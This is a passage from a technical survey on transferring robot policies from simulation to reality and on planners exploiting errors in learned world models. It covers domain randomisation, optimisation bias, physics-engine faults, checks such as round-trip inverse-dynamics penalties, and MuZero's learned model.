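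Researchers evolved networks to control a robot in a simulation with no noise, with as much random noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that much. They did five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, 30 runs in all. They then loaded the networks onto the robot and judged how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match was best when the simulated noise equalled the measured noise.

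This result is modest evidence against a suggestion in earlier work that noise beyond the measured level might help by blurring the simulator's remaining mistakes. It is only modest because Jakobi and colleagues scored the behaviours by eye and because, as they say, a Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. But there is good reason to expect too much noise to hurt, since a policy can come to depend on noise as well as on precision.

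### Why the best policy looks better than it is

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's settings, such as masses, friction and delays. It usually keeps each set of values for a whole run, whereas noise changes from moment to moment. The policy has to cope with many versions of the world because nobody knows which is right.

Even then, the score of the best policy will be too high on average. Suppose that a robot's floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough, and that there are three policies:

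| | Slippery floor | Rough floor | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tuned for slippery floors | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: tuned for rough floors | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C: cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An engineer who samples a single floor will pick A or B, whichever suits that floor, and report a score of 10. The best possible average is 6. With two sampled floors, half the time they match and the reported score is 10, and when they differ, C wins with 6. The average reported score is then 8, which is still too high. With four floors, it is 7.25.

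Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the *simulation optimisation bias*. Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, J(θ, ξ) for the return of a policy with parameters θ under those settings, and Ĵ_n(θ) for its average return over n sampled settings. Then

bias = E[ max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0.

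The bias cannot be negative because, in any sample, the winning policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy. The best policy's sample score equals its true score on average, so the winner's average sample score is at least that high. In the example, the bias is 4 with one floor, 2 with two and 1.25 with four. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows as n increases.

The engineer also loses real performance, because policy A averages 5 and C would have averaged 6. This loss of 1 is the *optimality gap*. With one sampled floor, the reported value of 10 exceeds policy A's true average by 5, the sum of the bias (4) and the optimality gap (1). If reality is one more draw from the same distribution, this sum is the expected model bracket.

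The sampled floors in this example are fair, but choosing the winner still inflates its score. If every version of the simulator shares a fault, that fault adds further error, which sampling more versions does not reduce.

### A rule for when to stop training

Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require the true best policy. Muratore and colleagues' algorithm, SPOTA, estimates how much a policy could still gain and stops training when the estimate is small enough:

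1. Sample a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Sample several fresh sets. On each one, train a reference policy, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and the reference in each of the reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and the same noise, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
4. If the candidate wins, look for another reference that does better in that simulator. If there is none, count the difference as zero.
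5. Resample the differences many times to get an upper confidence bound on their average. If the bound is at most a chosen threshold β, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

The references have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison, which makes the test strict. The expected difference is the candidate's optimality gap plus the bias, and neither can be negative, so a small difference means that both are small. At a confidence level of 95 percent, the candidate's average return should be within β of the best possible with a probability of about 95 percent. That holds only if training finds the best or nearly the best policy for each set. A weak training algorithm produces weak references, and the candidate then passes too easily.

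Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but they failed on the real machines in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. The SPOTA policies mostly worked on the real machines without any training on them.

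Policies from EPOpt did too. EPOpt is an older method that also randomises the simulator but has no such stopping rule, so the experiment is good evidence for randomisation and weaker evidence for the rule. The rule also takes a lot of computation, because every round trains several policies that nobody will use.

All the policies did worse on the real cart than in simulation. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the cart's badly worn plastic gear wheel was the cause. Their simulator did not model wear, so no settings could have reproduced the effect.

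### What randomisation can guarantee

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove results about how well randomisation can work under ideal conditions. They assume that the real world matches an unknown one of the simulators in the set, and that training finds the policy with the best average return across the set. They ask how far this policy's return in the real world falls below that of the best policy for that world.

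The argument starts from a simple strategy that tries the actions that distinguish the simulators, rules out the simulators that don't fit the results, and then plays the best policy for the one that is left. Suppose there are M simulators and this strategy never loses more than C points in any of them. The randomised policy has the best average, so its average loss is at most C. Its losses over all M simulators therefore add up to at most MC, and since no loss is negative, its loss in the real world is at most MC. With 20 simulators and a strategy that loses at most 3 points, the limit is 60 points.

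For a task of H steps, the total loss grows no faster than about the square root of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the task 100 times longer therefore raises the total loss at most about tenfold, so the average loss per step falls. If every pair of simulators differs clearly somewhere, the total loss grows only as the cube of the logarithm of H.

These guarantees need several conditions:

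- The policy must have a memory. Without one it cannot use what has happened so far to work out which world it is in.
- The agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. A robot that can fall down a staircase may not survive its first experiment, and the loss can then grow in proportion to H.
- If there are infinitely many simulators, as when friction can take any value in a range, a fair share of them must resemble the real world. Otherwise the loss can again grow in proportion to H.

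The assumption that reality is in the set matters most in practice. Randomisation covers values that the engineer is unsure of, but it does not add mechanisms that the engineer left out. An engineer can widen the range of friction values until it surely includes that of the real floor. But if the engine does not model a battery, power never runs down in any randomised version, and a policy can learn to rely on full power at the end of a long job.

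### Keeping the agent away from bad physics

Sometimes an engineer knows where a simulator is wrong but can't practically fix it. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a neural network in a plasma simulator to control all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The simulator was generally accurate, but they knew it represented some conditions badly.

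They stopped the simulated run whenever the plasma entered such conditions and penalised the policy for it, a technique they call "learned-region avoidance". Without the penalty, an agent that would lose points over the remaining steps would gain by ending the run early.

The researchers also modelled the delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets of the real equipment, and varied properties of the plasma, such as its pressure and electrical resistance, over ranges taken from experiments. The network then ran on the real tokamak with no further training. In the main test, its average error was about 0.6 kiloamperes for the plasma's current and about 0.8 centimetres for the plasma's boundary. The researchers had considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable.

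Degrave and colleagues credit these measures together, so the result doesn't show how much the avoidance contributed. The penalty may also rule out the best way to run the machine, and avoidance only works for known faults.

### Faults that change test results

Simulator faults also affect agents that have not learned to exploit them. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) audited benchmarks that score robot policies by how often they complete a simulated task, and found a fault that mostly worked against the robot. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

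Zhou and colleagues wrote a program, SimuGuard, that records every physics step and looks for such events:

1. It looks for an object that has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed speed abruptly within one step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or stay in violent contact with its container.
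2. It works out how fast the object would be moving if it had simply fallen, and keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. A fall of 20 centimetres gives about 2 metres per second, so the object would have to exceed 3.
3. It drops the event if the robot could have caused it through another object, for example by shoving the basket that the can was in.

The program can then replay the episode from the beginning with the recorded motor commands. The replay matches the original bit for bit, so if the researchers change one setting and the result differs, that setting caused the change. From 0.1 seconds before the event until 0.2 seconds after it, they limited how fast the engine could push the ejected object away from whatever it overlapped.

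LingBot-VA was tested this way on five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. Of its 44 failures in 260 episodes, 40 contained a suspicious event, and 21 of those became successes in the replay. But 19 of its successes also contained one, and 10 of those became failures. A can that the engine throws out of a basket sometimes lands back in it. The success rate rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 percent, although 31 results changed. For a second policy, HyVLA, 4 failures became successes and 3 successes became failures. The same limit changed none of the results in 133 episodes without a suspicious event.

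The cause was a threshold in PhysX, the physics engine behind this benchmark. When PhysX calculates the distance between two shapes, it treats triangles below this threshold as having no area, and parts of the baskets' thin walls fell below it. The engine then calculated that the can was inside a wall it was not touching, typically by about 2 centimetres, and corrected this in one step. A correction of 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

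Domain randomisation would probably have missed this, because the threshold is the same in every randomised version of the simulator. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 positions without a robot, PhysX threw it out 91 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time when the can was ten times heavier.

A newer version of PhysX has a much smaller threshold. With that threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and HyVLA in 290 of 300, up from 269. HyVLA no longer led, as it had in the original scores. Zhou and colleagues also compared five policies' simulated results with their results on a real robot. The policies' ranking in the repaired engine matched their ranking on the robot, while their ranking in the original engine had not.

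A poorly chosen repair can make an agent worse at its task. Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping the speed limit on for whole episodes, and LingBot-VA's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 percent. People still need to check the events the detector flags, because on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of them were real faults.

The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, so these policies did not learn to exploit the fault. But the audit also found episodes in which an object stuck to a fully open gripper. A policy trained in that simulator could learn to carry objects without gripping them.

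### Checks for a physics engine

The easiest check is to rerun the finished policy with a shorter time step. A swimmer that exploits errors in Euler's method will slow down, while one that doesn't will move at about the same speed. The engineer can also record the total energy and look for increases that the motors did not supply.

Running the policy in a different engine can reveal faults specific to one engine. Across the same positions, PhysX threw the can out 91 percent of the time, while MuJoCo, which pushes overlapping objects apart more gently, did so 5 percent of the time. Agreement between engines is less informative, because they may share a fault, such as treating a flexible arm as rigid.

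With recordings from a real robot, the engineer can feed the same commands to the simulator and measure how far its states drift from the recorded ones. Aljalbout and colleagues call this drift the offline replay error. Measuring it is safe and takes few resources, but it only tests situations the robot has already been in, so it can miss exploits that occur in other situations. If several policies have run both in the simulator and on the real robot, the engineer can check whether those with higher scores in simulation also do better in reality. This check can also fail for a new policy that has found an exploit the older ones missed.

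A physics engine's faults are repeatable and easier to trace than a learned model's, and repairing one fixes it for everyone who uses the engine. But a learned model comes with a record of its training data, whether it predicts joint angles or whole videos, like the models now used to train some robot policies. If a plan leads far from anything in that record, the engineer has a reason to distrust the prediction. A physics engine has no such record to compare a plan with. Nothing about a can resting in a basket, a very ordinary situation for a robot, suggested that the engine would fail there.

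## Detecting plans that only work in the learned model

A learned model can make false predictions even about familiar states, and the training record can't be used to detect these errors. A planner can find and exploit them too, just by picking the plan with the highest predicted score.

### Why the winning plan's score is too high

Suppose that N plans are equally good, and that the model's score for each plan is its true value plus an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, and about two thirds of them are smaller than 1 point in either direction. But the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour, and that error averages about 1.54 points for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.85 for N = 10,000.

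The agent loses nothing here except an accurate forecast, because any of the plans would have served it equally well. It can lose real performance when the plans differ. Suppose that their true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ_v, and that the errors have standard deviation σ_e. If one plan scores D points more than another, it is really better by an average of

D × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

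If the plans' true values have a standard deviation of σ_v = 2 and the learned model's errors have a standard deviation of σ_e = 1, 80 percent of a plan's predicted lead is real. As a search closes in on good plans, the remaining candidates become more alike in quality, so σ_v shrinks. If σ_v falls to 0.5 while σ_e stays at 1, only 20 percent of a lead is real.

Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a slightly better plan on average. With a learned model, even that may not hold, because the model's errors are neither independent nor normally distributed. Most are small, but a few are huge, like the 20 points for the boat's route through the wall. Similar plans also tend to share the same error, so a search can move toward a large error step by step.

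### How three planners move towards errors

The cross-entropy method repeats the selection in every round, so its samples gather around plans that the model scores too highly. Averaging the K best sequences gives some protection because it tends to remove the effect of an error that benefits only one exact sequence. The errors that remain affect a wider region of plans.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also draws random sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. It then moves the distribution towards a weighted average of those sequences, in which higher scores count for more. If the weight is e raised to the score, a plan that the model overrates by 3 points counts about 20 times as much as an equally good plan with a correct score.

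Gradient descent on actions uses the fact that a neural network's output changes smoothly with its input. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* sets out the basic version:

1. Start with a random action sequence.
2. Run it through the learned model and measure the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. This is the predicted cost.
3. Calculate how a small change in each action would change that cost.
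4. Change all the actions slightly in the directions that lower it, and repeat.

The predicted cost of actions a is Ĉ(a) = C(a) + e(a), where C is the true cost and e is the model's error. The planner follows the gradient of Ĉ, which is the sum of the gradients of C and e. It can therefore lower the predicted cost by lowering either C or e, and the two cannot be distinguished from the gradient of Ĉ alone.

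People find adversarial examples for image classifiers in the same way, by holding the network fixed and adjusting the picture until the network outputs the label they want. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. A planner instead adjusts an action sequence until the learned model predicts that it reaches the goal.

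Gradients are effective at exploiting a learned model's errors because they coordinate many small changes. Suppose a plan consists of 100 numbers, such as 50 steps with two commands each, and the error is equally sensitive to all of them. If a planner changes every number by 0.01, the effects all add up when it follows the gradient, but mostly cancel when it picks each direction at random. Following the gradient therefore typically changes the error ten times as much (the square root of 100). Random sampling would almost never find the right combination of 100 directions.

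Training does little to prevent plans that only work in the learned model. It penalises wrong predictions for recorded states and actions, but it does not control how the prediction changes when the input changes slightly. In 50 test problems from PointMaze, a simulated maze, gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted distance to the goal, but the true distance did not fall with it. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between predicted and true distance on the same problems.

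### The fireballs in the Doom model

The Doom experiment in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* is the best-known early demonstration of a plan that only works in the learned model. They recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random, and used them to train a network to predict the next image in compressed form and whether the player would die. They then optimised a small policy, with 1,088 parameters, inside this learned model.

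The policy that learned to extinguish fireballs had an unusual advantage because its input included the model's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internals of the game engine.

Their remedy was to make the model more random. The model predicts a range of possible next images and draws one, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely it draws. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games:

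| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Raising the model's temperature adds randomness, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on a precise trick, but too much randomness makes the model too difficult to learn in. The best temperature, 1.15, produced a policy that beat the leading score of 820 on a public scoreboard. Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting only by playing the real game.

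### When more planning makes the plan worse

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. They tracked the predicted and true returns of individual plans during optimisation. For Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, gradient descent kept the predicted return high while the true return fell. The cross-entropy method had the same effect, but weaker. For Cartpole, a pole on a cart with a single motor, the model was already accurate after a few episodes, and neither method exploited it.

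More data and fewer controls do not guarantee safety, though. Boney and colleagues also trained a model of a simulated chemical reactor on about half a million steps of operation. The reactor has only three valves, but the plan covered 300 time steps, for a total of 900 numbers. After 10,000 rounds of gradient descent, the plan moved the valves abruptly, and the actual pressure broke the limit imposed on the plan.

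One fix is to add a second network, a denoising autoencoder, trained to remove random noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. The network changes unfamiliar stretches much more than familiar ones, so the planner can subtract the size of the change from the predicted return as a penalty. With this penalty, a plan for controlling a reactor reached the target in about ten hours, much faster than the hand-designed controller.

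On Half-cheetah, with models trained for 300 episodes, the penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method from 10,955 to 12,967, although both figures varied by about 3,000. Gradient descent failed completely without the penalty and averaged 12,796 with it. The penalty also discourages exploration. When Boney and colleagues trained agents from scratch with it, the agents learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes.

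Tian and colleagues measured how often longer planning does harm. They used three publicly released models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which predict compressed camera images. In the standard setting for two of the models, the cross-entropy method runs for 30 rounds, drawing 300 action sequences in each round and keeping the best 30. After every round, the researchers executed the method's current plan from the starting state to see when it worked and when it stopped working.

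In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, the plan solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout. The success rate fell less with LeWM, from 68 to 64 percent on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80 to 77 percent on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

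Of the problems a planner solves after at least one round, the *adversarial rate* is the share on which its final plan fails. On Wall, the planner solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those, a rate of 52 percent. The rate slightly overstates the harm because the planner has 30 chances to succeed by luck, one per round, but luck cannot explain most of the failures. In all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the successful plan with the failing one, the model gave the failing plan the lower cost. On two other tasks, the same planner and type of model had an adversarial rate of zero.

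Stopping the planner earlier is a poor solution because no single stopping point suits every problem. The planner solved 82 percent of the Wall problems at some point, but stopping after any fixed number of rounds would have solved at most 56 percent. Drawing three times as many sequences also gave no significant gain.

Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from the same round on Wall to measure how much of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost. The average was 85 percent in round 10 but only 44 percent in round 20. We would expect this drop from the selection formula once the easy improvements are gone.

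### What was wrong with the Wall model

Tian and colleagues traced the high rate on Wall to a fault in the training data. In the recorded images the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both versions. Its error on held-out data looked normal because the held-out data contained the same fault. The planner then found oversized actions that looked right according to the wrong positions.

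Retraining the model on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 percent and raised the success rate from 39 to 82 percent. An engineer who finds a high adversarial rate should therefore look at what the failing plans have in common before adding any penalty, because the cause may be simple.

Lower average error does not always mean less exploitation. Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal averages in LeWM for TwoRoom, which cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7 to 10 percent.

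### Checking a plan against its own prediction

It is hard to recognise a bad plan from the model's prediction. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that the planner had solved at some point. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing would be right half the time. The predicted cost was right 51 percent of the time on Wall and 55 percent on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example was right 47 and 46 percent of the time. The best of the other scores based on predicted states reached 63 percent.

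The planner has optimised both kinds of plan to end near the goal, which is an ordinary state, so the predicted ending looks familiar whether or not the plan will work. Boney and colleagues' penalty uses more information because it evaluates actions and states together, and a familiar action and a familiar state can still be an impossible combination.

Limiting the actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 39 to 52 percent but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3 percent of the actions had been out of range, so the planner was combining ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts.

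Tian and colleagues' *round-trip check* asks whether the predicted states fit the planned actions. It uses an *inverse-dynamics* network, which estimates what action leads from one state to the next:

1. Train the network on recorded pairs of consecutive states and the actions between them.
2. During planning, give the network each pair of consecutive states that the world model predicts for a candidate plan.
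3. Compare the network's estimate with the actions in the plan.
4. Add the squared mismatch to the plan's predicted cost.

These world models predict one state for every five actions. Many sets of five actions lead to the same state (for example, three steps right and one left ends where two steps right does), so the states before and after don't determine the individual actions. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, the network predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a network trained to predict the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

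For a plan of H blocks of five actions, the mismatch is

r = (1/H) Σ ‖ g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s_t ‖²,

where ẑ_t and ẑ_{t+1} are consecutive predicted states, g is the network's estimate and s_t is the sum of the planned actions in block t. The planner then minimises Ĉ + λr, and the weight λ adjusts to the spread of costs and mismatches among the current candidates. Suppose that a plan contains moves adding up to 10 units, but the predicted states look like those that follow a move of 5. The mismatch for that block is 25, and the plan drops in the ranking.

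The penalty can miss some bad plans and still work, as long as the best good plan scores higher than every bad one after penalties are subtracted. It can fail when the model's false prediction is consistent with the actions. If the boat's model predicts that the throttle will move the boat smoothly forward through the wall, as it would in open water, the network recovers the right commands and adds no penalty.

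The table gives Tian and colleagues' results for all 13 combinations of model, task and planner. The agent carries out one final plan without replanning. In PushT, it pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Reacher it moves a jointed arm to a target.

| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
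| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
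| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with an adversarial rate of 14 percent or more, and five of those gains were statistically significant. It brought no significant gain in the other six, and success fell in five of them. So it makes sense to measure the adversarial rate before using the check, and Tian and colleagues suggest measuring it on about 50 problems. Reacher gained little despite its high rate. Its actions are torques on joints, and the sum of five torques predicts the resulting movement less well than the sum of five steps across a room.

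The check's network trained in 15 minutes or less, the world model needed no retraining, and planning took 0.2 to 3.1 percent longer. On Wall with DINO-WM, the check cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 percent, even though the model still contained the faulty positions. A penalty on disagreement among several models gave a rate of 61 percent there.

Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) had already added an inverse-dynamics penalty to the planning cost in *ACID*. They objected that the usual cost depends only on where a plan is predicted to end. Their penalty compared individual actions instead of sums of actions, and *ACID* reported gains with four world models, according to Tian and colleagues. When Tian and colleagues reran the per-action comparison with their own network, success without replanning rose to 64 percent on Wall and 71 percent on Cube, less than with sums. When the agent could replan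 on Wall, the per-action penalty lowered success from 88 to 76 percent. The two methods have the same target if a model predicts a state after every action.

Other work supports the idea that actions and predicted states should match. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict future images and actions together, and found that how well the two match separates successful from failed rollouts in many tasks. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to distinguish the consequences of the recorded action from those of alternatives. This improved planning even with a model whose training already included inverse dynamics.

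### Retraining the model or restricting the gradient

Executing the planner's plans and retraining the model on what actually happened is an obvious fix, but it mostly failed in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, which tested it with DINO-WM and gradient descent on actions. Success stayed at 76 percent on PushT and 80 percent on Wall. On PointMaze it rose from 68 to 88 percent, still below the cross-entropy method's 92 percent. Retraining did not shrink the gap between predicted and true cost. Correcting the model on plans the optimiser has already found probably leaves many other errors for it to exploit.

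The paper's other method, *adversarial world modelling*, worked better. For each recorded step, the researchers calculated which small changes to the state and action would most increase the model's prediction error, then trained the model to predict the recorded next state despite those changes. This makes the prediction less sensitive to small changes, so a planner following the gradient encounters fewer steep errors.

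After this training, gradient descent succeeded on 92 percent of PushT problems, 98 percent of PointMaze and 96 percent of Wall. On Reacher, success rose by 34 points to 76 percent. These rates equalled or exceeded those of the cross-entropy method, which took about ten times as long. The training needs no access to the real environment beyond the original recordings. However, it sacrifices some accuracy, because a changed action would really lead to a slightly different state. Large changes would train the model on false physics, and the researchers found that they can hurt performance.

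In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) changed the planner instead. Their planner, GRASP, adjusts a plan's intermediate states as well as its actions, and penalises any state that differs from what the model predicts from the previous one. It can therefore work on all the steps at once, but the optimiser can also exploit the model's errors by making small changes to the states. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and moved each one a tiny distance along the gradient. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in a single step, without any action.

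GRASP therefore blocks the gradient that passes through the model's state input and keeps the one that passes through the actions. On PushT with plans of 40 steps, it succeeded in 59.0 percent of trials with the block and 46.6 percent without it. GRASP still needs the blocked gradient at times, so it occasionally takes ordinary gradient steps through the whole rollout. Without those steps, success fell to 1.6 percent. Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable cost can omit the state gradient and still have only physically consistent plans as its best solutions.

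However, all these success rates are for plans run in the learned model. A planner that exploited the model more effectively would also score higher, so the results show that GRASP is a better optimiser but not that it is safer. Running the plans in the real environment would show whether it is.

### Why some agents show little exploitation

*Dream-MPC* found only a small gap between predicted and actual return on its pendulum task, but it optimises its plans only lightly against the model. It starts from five action sequences suggested by a trained policy, which keeps the search near familiar behaviour, and improves each with a single gradient step. The version tested for exploitation uses 75 model predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for a planner that used the cross-entropy method. Under the assumptions of the selection calculation, the best of five plans has an average error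 of only 1.16 in its favour. On some other tasks, planning further ahead or taking more gradient steps lowered Dream-MPC's real score.

Replanning also hides bad plans. When Tian and colleagues let the cross-entropy method make a second plan on Wall with DINO-WM, it succeeded 88 percent of the time, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. The standard settings for that test also stop each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. But replanning did not remove the problem on Cube, where the check still raised success from 70 to 81 percent. Replanning also can't help an agent whose first mistake is irreversible, such as a robot that drops a glass.

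### Failures that come from the scoring

A plan can fail even when the model predicted its outcome correctly. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that optimise a long plan, carry out only the first part and then plan again. The usual objective measures how close the agent will be to the goal at the end of the long plan, but the agent replans before it gets there. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead repaired performance on PushT and TwoRoom, which showed that the model was usable even though it had looked like the problem.

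A harder version of TwoRoom, called Far Door, exposed another fault in the scoring. Reaching a goal behind a wall can require moving away from it first, and a planner that minimises distance to the goal may just press against the wall. A round-trip check would not have caught this, because the agent can still move exactly as predicted. The best distance-based objective Vesessook and Yang tried succeeded 26.5 percent of the time. Giving the agent intermediate targets, and a separate controller to reach them, raised this to between 78.8 and 92.7 percent.

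An engineer can check whether the model is at fault by executing the plan and comparing the state it reaches with the predicted one. If the states differ, the model is wrong about that plan. If they match and the task is still not done, either the scoring is wrong or the search stopped too soon.

It is better to compare predicted and true costs for many candidate plans than for the winner alone. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) executes the candidates and checks whether their true costs rank them in the same order as their predicted costs. It checks the candidates with the lowest predicted costs separately, because the cross-entropy method uses only those, and a model can rank thousands of poor plans correctly while misranking the best few.

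Both costs in this test depend on the model's compressed version of the camera image. If the compression drops a detail that matters, such as whether the gripper has closed on the cube, the predicted and true costs can agree perfectly while the robot fails. The engineer therefore needs a separate record of whether the robot completed the task.

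## How much search a learned model can bear: MuZero and perfect-model search

Unlike models that predict compressed camera images, MuZero's model is trained to predict only rewards, values and good moves, not images or board positions. DeepMind developed MuZero from AlphaZero, which plays the same board games using their exact rules. Comparing the two kinds of search shows what a planner loses when a learned model replaces the rules, and how that loss changes as the planner searches more.

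### From AlphaZero to MuZero

AlphaZero, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), combines a tree search with a neural network that takes a position and outputs a policy prior and a value estimate. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), this search uses the rules of the game to determine which position follows each move, which moves are legal, when the game is over, and who won.

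MuZero replaces all of this with three learned functions:

1. The *representation function* h turns what the agent has observed, such as recent screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
2. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
3. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy prior and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

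MuZero receives the legal moves for the actual position, but not for positions deeper in the search tree. Its search can therefore place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not forbid this, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games, and they train it to keep predicting the same result after a game is over.

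All three functions learn together. The training algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first moment with h, and then feeds g the next five actions that the agent really took. The loss is

Σ_k [ l_r(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + l_v(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + l_p(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ],

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term compares the predicted reward with the actual reward u. The second compares the predicted value with z, which is the final result in a board game. In Atari, z is the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of the rest. The third compares the policy prior with π, the share of its visits that the search gave to each action. No term compares the hidden state with the real one.

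Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of such models. A *Bellman update* takes a function v that assigns a value to each state, and replaces the value of state s with the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state:

E[ R(s, a) + γ v(s′) ], with a chosen by policy π.

A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if it produces the same updates as the environment. Such a model can leave out anything that doesn't affect those updates, such as the colour of the water in the boat race.

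*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) drops the set of functions but keeps the set of policies, and requires the model to give the correct value of every policy in it. It also proves that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in these values. The weakest such condition that guarantees optimal planning is that the model values every deterministic policy correctly. MuZero trains only on the behaviour of policies it has followed, but search is useful because it considers other behaviour.

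This design also prevents engineers from comparing MuZero's predicted state with the state the agent reaches, because the hidden state need not resemble the environment's state. They can still compare the predicted rewards and values with real ones.

### What the policy prior does in the search

Each simulation starts from the present state and works its way down the tree. At every state, it takes the action with the highest value of

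Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × c(s).

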